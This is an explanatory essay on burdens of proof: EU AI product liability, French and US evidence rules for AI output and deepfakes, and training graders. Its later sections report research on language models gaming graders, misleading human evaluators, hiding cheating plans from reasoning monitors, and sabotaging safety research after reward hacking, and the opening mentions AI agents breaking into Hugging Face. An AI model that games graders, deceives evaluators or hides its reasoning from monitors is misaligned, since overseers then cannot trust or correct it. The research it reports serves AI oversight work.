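The EU rewrote its product liability law partly to deal with claims that an AI system caused harm. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makers are liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

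Under the Directive, software is now a product, including software accessed through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or source code alone. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

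Under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not use the Directive to recover its losses from the OpenAI agents' break-in. Someone rejected by a discriminatory hiring system could not use it either.

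The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so the two regimes will overlap for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But a substantially modified product counts as a new one. An update or continued learning can therefore bring an older AI system under the new rules if it changes what the system does and increases the risk in a way the maker had not foreseen.

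### The duty to disclose and the five presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must, at her request, order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order can require the maker to compile new documents from existing data and, where proportionate, to present them in an understandable form. It must not go beyond what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The maker can also request evidence from the claimant.

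Article 10 then lets her rely on presumptions in five situations:

| Trigger | What the court presumes | How the maker could respond |
|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Prove by other means that the product was safe |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that it complied, or that the breach did not make it unsafe |
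| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Show that the product worked properly, or that nobody could have foreseen the use |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that something else caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Show that proof is not so difficult, that the claim is unlikely, or that it is false |

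The maker has the right to rebut all five, but the Directive does not specify what evidence would be enough, so the last column only gives examples. If the app had told the woman to take ten times her usual dose, a court might well find an obvious malfunction. If the dose was only a third too high, she would probably need the fifth presumption.

The first presumption is stricter than an ordinary adverse inference because it does not depend on how likely the missing evidence was to be unfavourable. It is fairer than it looks, since the duty covers only evidence the maker has.

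The fifth presumption mainly lowers the threshold of proof. National courts often require a high degree of probability, but the claimant now only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI system works. If a court normally requires a probability of 90 per cent and takes "likely" to mean more than 50 per cent, showing that a defect is 60 per cent likely will now be enough, unless the maker rebuts the presumption. In Ireland, where civil claims already need only be more probable than not, this may change little.

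Presuming both a defect and a causal link can favor the claimant too much. Each can be likely when the two together are not, as in Cheng's example of the negligent driver, so a court should also consider how likely the whole claim is.

### How far member states have got

A directive has to become national law before a victim can generally rely on it against a private company. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries may miss it. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, shows that in June Hungary had finished, 13 countries were working on it, and 13 others, including France, Spain and Poland, had made no significant progress. Some of these classifications are uncertain, since Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* lists published drafts in Poland and Lithuania at about the same time. Germany published its law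 on 27 October, while Spain was still at an early stage that month.

Countries are not supposed to make the rules stricter or more lenient, but the Swedish and Finnish drafts dropped the word "excessive" from the fifth presumption, which would make it easier to use. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as a company that supplied the maker's software. An independent expert can examine source code or training data before the opposing side sees it. The German parliament did not adopt a proposed ban on "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand files in the hope of finding something useful.

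### The directive that the Commission withdrew

People whose losses the Directive does not cover can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help them. According to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, the proposal was meant to set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage from AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

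*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The centre-right replied that the AI Act is enough. The Act imposes safety duties, but it does not help a victim prove that a breach of them harmed her.

Under an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026, courts can order disclosure of an AI system's logs and technical documents in any claim for damages, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. If a party refuses without good reason to hand over documents that the AI Act requires, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the damage results from a breach of the AI Act, the court presumes the causal link unless the defendant rebuts it. A third party that refuses to disclose faces a penalty of up to €10,000,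 which a large company might choose to pay rather than disclose.

### Presuming that a model used a protected work

Writers who suspect that a developer trained a model on their books have a similar problem, because they cannot see the training data. A French bill would let a civil court presume that the provider of a model or system used a protected work if some indication makes this plausible. The provider would then have to prove that it had not used the work. *IA et droit d'auteur* (Bouhadjera, 2026) explains that a model's reproduction of passages from a book could be such an indication. The court would still have to decide whether the use was legal.

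The bill is not law. The Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026, and a committee of the National Assembly approved it on 2 June. The full Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 19 November. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* gives 4 February as a possible new date, but the Assembly had not officially set a date by 20 November. In a resolution that does not bind the Commission, the European Parliament has asked for an EU-wide presumption against providers that do not meet their transparency duties.

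Most of the dispute in France is about what should trigger the presumption. One member of the Assembly wanted to require several serious and consistent indications instead of one. The committee refused because authors would again find proof too difficult. *Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) proposed lifting the presumption for providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties, and the committee rejected that too. The exception would have rewarded openness, but a general description of the training data may not reveal whether the data included a particular book.

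Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, objects that proving a work was absent from billions of words would expose trade secrets. An independent expert could search the data confidentially, as in Germany, but that would not help a developer that kept no complete record of its training data. The writers' society SGDL (2026) reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, suggested also applying the presumption to pending cases. This would help authors who have already sued, but it comes too late to affect which records developers kept.

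Mensch would prefer a levy on the revenue of all AI providers in Europe to fund creative work. Nobody would have to prove anything, but a developer would pay the same whether or not it used protected works.

### What the cost rule recommends

Suppose 30 per cent of claims like the diabetic woman's are true, and that proving a claim costs the claimant 200 while disproving one costs the maker 20. Under Hay and Spier's rule, the expected cost per claim is 0.3 × 200 = 60 if claimants carry the burden and 0.7 × 20 = 14 if makers do. Makers should therefore carry it, as they should whenever more than about 9 per cent of claims are true.

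The Directive instead leaves the burden on claimants and is meant to make their evidence cheaper to obtain. If disclosure reduces the claimant's cost to 40, and handing over records costs the maker 5 in every case, the expected cost is 0.3 × 40 + 5 = 17. This approach is almost as good as moving the burden and attracts fewer unfounded claims.

The 30 per cent is not fixed, because the burden of proof can affect how many unfounded claims are brought. If the maker carries the burden, it will pay up to 20 to settle an unfounded claim, so more people may bring one. With 30 true claims, the cost comparison reverses once there are more than 300 unfounded ones. The Directive guards against this by requiring claimants to show that their claim is plausible before they can get disclosure, and to show that it is likely before the fifth presumption applies.

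The rule also leaves out useful products that makers withdraw or never launch. Suppose the insulin app earns its maker 10 per user and is worth another 40 to each user. If mistaken liability costs the maker 12 per user and it cannot raise the price, it will withdraw the app, and society will lose 50 per user. French industry groups have warned that some models could become unavailable in France if the copyright bill passes, but they named none (Boero 2026, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*).

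### Whether makers will keep logs

Disproof costs only 20 if the maker has good records, and the rule affects whether it keeps them. Suppose 100 people claim 1,000 each, 30 of them rightly, and only the logs can show who is right. If the maker has logs, it must disclose them. Leaving out the cost of keeping logs and handing them over, the maker pays:

| | No logs | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants carry the burden | 0 | 30,000 |
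| Maker carries the burden | 100,000 | 31,400 |

Keeping logs costs the maker 30,000 in damages if claimants carry the burden of proof, but saves it 68,600 if the maker carries it. The saving is largest for makers whose systems are rarely to blame. If 90 of the 100 claims were true, it would be only 9,800.

A disclosure duty on its own therefore gives makers a reason to record less, since they cannot disclose records they never had. The Directive partly offsets this, because a product that lacks legally required logging equipment breaks a mandatory safety rule, which triggers the second presumption. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including logging, to December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, unless another law requires logs, a maker's main reason to keep them is that it will struggle to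 rebut the fifth presumption without them.

CNews' *IA générative* (2026) reports that supporters of the French bill hope for a similar effect on training data, with the risk of lawsuits leading developers to document their sources and sign licences. The incentive is real, but a developer that used many protected works without permission might still prefer to have no records, because it would lose only the cases where an author found an indication that their work was used and would avoid the rest.

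### The positions of the two sides

Business groups mostly object to vagueness. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the Commission to explain how courts should apply the presumptions, because terms such as "excessive difficulties" are undefined. Jones Day, writing for companies, warns that the presumptions may in practice reverse the burden of proof. That fairly describes what happens once a presumption applies, but the claimant must first establish one of the triggers. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because makers cannot plan which records to keep if they do not know what a court will accept.

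On the other side, the European consumer federation BEUC had asked lawmakers for a full reversal of the burden of proof. Supporters of the French bill think its partial shift is the minimum needed. Public Sénat's *Intelligence artificielle* quotes the bill's sponsor, Laure Darcos, comparing an author's present position to David's against Goliath. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), published in a French law journal, argues that secrecy about training data deprives authors of an effective right to go to court.

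The economic research supports neither side completely. The cost of evidence is a reason to put the burden of proof on makers, but the risk of unfounded claims is a reason to leave some of it on claimants. Gómez warns that careful people may stop taking care if they have to prove they were careful. That warning applies less here, because makers are liable even if they were careful. But a maker of a safe product still has to pay to rebut a presumption, which reduces its reward for making the product safe.

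### Signs that the presumptions are too weak or too strong

There will be little evidence in the first few years, because the rules cover only new products and victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The Commission must evaluate the Directive by 9 December 2030 and publish a database of final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. The database will not include settlements or claims that victims never brought, so the evaluation needs other data too.

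If the presumptions are too weak, claims will remain rare even where hospitals or safety regulators record many injuries involving AI systems. Claimants will obtain disclosure and then give up because they cannot afford an expert to interpret the files. Makers may also start recording less. An inspector could check this by comparing the logs of similar products from before and after December 2026.

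If the EU's liability rules are too strong, defendants will settle many claims for slightly less than it would cost to disprove them. Makers will withhold products from the EU that they sell in similar countries, and insurers will raise premiums by more than the growth in valid claims. Britain could be a useful comparison for a while, since its Law Commission only began consulting on similar rules for software in October 2026. Products could also be missing from the EU for other reasons, such as the AI Act, so the comparison should focus on products for which liability is the main difference.

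Independent experts could test this more directly by examining the logs in a sample of cases that claimants won through the fifth presumption and cases that they narrowly lost. The presumption is too weak if most of the claimants who narrowly lost were right. It is too strong if most of the winners were wrong, unless wrongly refusing a victim is much worse than wrongly holding a maker liable. If Sweden and Finland keep their easier trigger, their cases would show whether a lower threshold brings in more true claims or mainly more false ones.

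## Applying the analysis to claims that AI systems make

An AI system's output can be a claim, for example that two photographs show the same face or that a proof is correct. Courts are starting to decide when such output counts as evidence. Developers face the same question on a much larger scale during training, when a person or program grades a model's answers.

### Machine conclusions without an expert

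In US federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI must meet Rule 702's reliability requirements for expert testimony. The rule does not clearly apply to someone without expertise who reports AI output, such as an officer who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

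Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft from the committee he chairs. The party offering the output would have to establish that it:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
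- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

A party offering an AI system's output as evidence must meet the preponderance standard, which means showing that something is more likely true than not. The party would also have to give its opponent fair notice, and would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can describe the system's training and point to studies that found a low error rate.

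This puts the burden on whoever chose to use the machine. That party may not have built the system, but unlike a defendant, it can refuse to buy one that comes without test results, which gives the seller a reason to run tests.

The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline. Three supported the published version without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared stricter standards for location data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit. Others expected the cost of experts to favour rich litigants.

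Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) objected that the proposed rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It plausibly could, because an expert can be expensive and do badly under cross-examination, while nobody can cross-examine a program. If both routes require the same proof of reliability, a party with a weak case may prefer the program. The revised draft reduces this advantage by ordinarily requiring an expert at the admissibility stage, but the jury might still never hear from one.

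The Justice Department opposed the rule altogether. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes its prediction of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". The department considers existing rules adequate and the problem hypothetical. One witness at the January hearings, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, had found no case in which anyone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. Federal public defenders, however, told the committee that they were already seeing AI analysis without an expert in criminal cases. A program that infers from a phone's messages who the key contacts are, for example, does an analyst's work, whereas one that copies the phone's contents may need no expert. A search of reported cases could easily miss such evidence, because evidence that nobody challenges rarely leads to a written ruling.

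On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to seek approval for the rule or publish the revised draft for comment. In June, the committee above it also took no action and left the draft for further study. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee heard from outside experts in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

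Bellin would instead apply the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, and an AI system can't be cross-examined. But that could equally be a reason to keep the system's statement out.

### When one side says a recording is fake

Rule 707 would cover only output that a party admits came from AI, so it would not cover deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents presented as real. At present, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. A witness who recognises the people in the video may be sufficient, although a witness can also recognise people in a fake.

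The committee has a working draft, Rule 901(c), that would divide the burden. The party alleging a deepfake could not rely on the allegation alone and would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the item. If it did, the other party would have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Suppose parties offer 1,000 recordings, of which 20 are fake. Opponents can produce some evidence of fabrication against 12 of the fakes and 50 of the genuine ones. The judge then has to examine 62 recordings instead of 1,000, and 8 fakes go unexamined. But 81 per cent of the 62 are genuine, so a judge who relied on these totals alone would admit them all. The examination is useful only if it brings out new evidence. If 90 per cent of the people with genuine recordings can produce the original file, and nobody with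 a fake can, 5 genuine recordings and 12 fakes will lack one. Each of those 17 is 29 per cent likely to be genuine, so the judge should exclude them.

The first step is the weak point of the draft. The Justice Department's representative asked how anyone could meet its requirement if deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, answered that the device a file came from, or its place among other files, might reveal that it was fake. Furman saw the opposite danger, that a defendant might meet the requirement simply by swearing that he was not the person in the video. If courts accepted that, almost anyone facing a damaging recording could demand an inquiry.

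Courts also have little experience with deepfake challenges. In a survey of federal trial judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with one. Of the others, 82 per cent said they would require some initial showing before considering such a challenge, and a narrow majority wanted new rules. The small number is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare, since a successful deepfake would not have been challenged. In one case the judges described, a defendant had fabricated audiovisual evidence that got somebody else indicted.

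The committee has so far chosen to keep the draft ready in case the problem grows. This avoids regulating too early, but rules take years to adopt. Even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. At the October meeting, OpenAI and Meta warned that it was becoming harder to establish whether recordings were genuine (International Business Times UK, *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake*, 2026), but the committee still appeared split.

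Ontario may move faster. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal for civil cases that was awaiting the attorney general's approval in November. Under the consultation version, if a party challenged the authenticity of AI evidence, it would be inadmissible unless the party offering it showed, on the balance of probabilities, that its value as proof exceeded its prejudicial effect. This test differs from the American one. A judge must decide how likely a video is to be real before weighing its value, and the Ontario wording sets no minimum for that probability.

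### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required English prosecutors who relied on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal because it thought that the requirement was burdensome and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data entered. After Parliament repealed the section, courts relied on a common-law presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary, which put the burden on the person disputing the output.

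Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, usually because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. A defendant could have rebutted the presumption with evidence of such a bug, but the error records belonged to the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu.

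In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The Post Office treated a shortfall in unreliable accounts as a definite loss and left the accused to show that no money was missing. The presumption was therefore only part of the cause, but it made the failure to disclose much more damaging.

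A report from a computer that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence of a crime. Suppose Horizon had been correct in 99.5 per cent of 10,000 branches, and that 25 branch managers had stolen money. The system would have reported about 50 false shortfalls and 25 real ones, so only about one in three managers with a reported shortfall would have been a thief. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the crime is rarer than the error.

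As a first step towards reform, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. It distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. That distinction may be as hard to draw as the one that troubled the panellists in Boston.

Paul Marshall and colleagues suggested dividing the burden in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known errors, audits and security records. If these revealed a possible problem, that party would have to prove that the problem did not affect the evidence. This takes less work than proving every computer reliable, and the accused would not need to find a bug in records they have never seen. But the rule also gives companies a reason not to record bugs, so a missing error log would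 have to count as a problem.

### Graders as acceptance rules

A court usually judges a machine that somebody built for another purpose, whereas a grader used in training helps shape the machine it judges. The model produces many answers, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores therefore work as an acceptance rule, even if nobody tells the model what the rule is.

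Suppose a grader accepts 10 per cent of ordinary wrong answers but 60 per cent of wrong answers that cite an impressive source. Before training, only 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers cite one, so the grader accepts 12.5 per cent of all wrong answers. Training then rewards citations until every wrong answer has one, and the grader accepts 60 per cent. Unlike a jury's mistake, which affects one case, a grader's mistake shapes the model's later answers, so an error rate measured before training may be far too low afterwards.

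*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained a language model on reasoning problems, using another model to grade its answers. The model being trained ended up producing only short openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, because the grader often marked them correct.

Human evaluators can be misled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback that rewarded answers people would approve, then gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

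Even a grader that never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one can teach a bad habit. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is then better than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring answers as follows:

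correct = 1, "I don't know" = 0, wrong = −t / (1 − t)

This is the same error-cost formula. With a 75 per cent threshold, a wrong answer loses 3 points, which is the weight the licensing authority gave to a wrong acceptance.

OpenAI's account of the paper compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, while a small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher if only correct answers count. With one point for each correct answer and a penalty of 3 for each wrong one, it would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer one −56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, which suggests that a threshold has little effect unless the model was trained to follow it.

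### Debate

A grader cannot penalise errors it doesn't notice. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two models to argue against each other before a judge, like opposing advocates in a trial. Suppose an answer depends on an argument with 1,000 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. If a step is wrong, the opponent can point to it, so the judge does not have to read the rest. In the paper's mathematical model, a judge who can check only short arguments can decide far harder questions with two debaters than with a single adviser, provided that both debaters play perfectly.

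The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were random.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that showing people one written argument for each of two answers did not help them with hard reading questions. Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

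*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without arguments. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Accuracy also improved as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive skill could have helped the wrong side just as much.

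In both studies, debaters could quote the hidden story and software confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the judges had verifiable evidence. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. On all of them, judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read something the judge could not, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Much of the measured benefit may therefore come from access to checkable facts, and developers should be careful about expecting the same benefit in disputes that are only about reasoning.

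Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither side can find, even if the two are equally capable. The honest debater can say only that the conclusion is wrong, which is also what a dishonest opponent would say about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes that one model break its claim into smaller ones and the other estimate how likely each of these is to be true. The second model then has to give probabilities that the first cannot show to be wrong, but does not have to find the flaw. The result is theoretical. The proof that honesty wins requires that the honest argument not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and many real arguments may not meet this condition.

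### Training models to give checkable answers

Prover-verifier training has the same goal, and uses one model to produce answers and another to check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a large model in two roles on primary-school mathematics problems. The model earned rewards for convincing a small verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and wrong ones when it played the "sneaky" prover. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution.

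The verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, though they had played no part in the training. But they became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which the developer must keep out of use. Training only for correct answers improved accuracy about twice as much, but it produced solutions that were harder for people to check.

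*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to advanced proofs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and added a second check on whether those faults were real, because the verifier could otherwise score well by reporting faults that did not exist. The model writing the proofs also had to assess its own work, and it received a higher reward for reporting an error than for claiming that a faulty proof was complete. With a great deal of computing time per problem, it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. Mathematics suits this approach because a careful reader can check a proof without outside facts, whereas a verifier has much less to check in a medical diagnosis or a forecast.

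### How far the legal comparison holds

Designers of training rules have one advantage over courts. A grading program applies the same rule every time, whereas a judge may be tempted to abandon an announced rule once she has seen the evidence. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) uses this advantage. After answering, a model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The training process rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report can lower the score for the original answer. In the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. The dean in Hart and colleagues' example could not get her professors to show her their rejection letters because she would use them only to pay the professors less. The trainer can agree not to use the reports to lower the answer's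 score and still learn where the model goes wrong. However, this protection ends if the developer later uses the confessions to choose which behaviour to train away.

The comparison is weaker where a legal rule relies on what a party knows about itself. Tetenov's approval rule works because a company that knows its drug is useless does not seek approval. A model may not reliably know how it reached an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. An adverse inference from the omission would be unsafe, because the experiment cannot distinguish a model that conceals the hint from one that cannot tell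 that the hint affected its answer.

Another difference is that drug trials are expensive, while a model can produce one more argument for almost nothing. If a grader wrongly accepts 5 per cent of bad arguments and judges each one independently, a model that submits 20 bad arguments has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. A developer cannot rely on expense to limit the number of attempts, but it can set a limit or count every attempt, as a trial registry does.

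Finally, the threat of a fine affects people who have never paid one, while a penalty in training works by changing the model that receives it, and the change may not be the one the developer wanted. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its written reasoning often revealed the plan, so a second model could catch it. When the researchers also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave that out and often went on cheating. Like the companies that destroy bad test results, it removed the evidence that was being penalised.

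The wording of a rule given to an AI model during training can also change how the model behaves where the rule does not apply. Law has no close equivalent, since a legislature that permitted fraud in one market would not expect people to become more honest in others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly elsewhere, including by sabotaging safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared.
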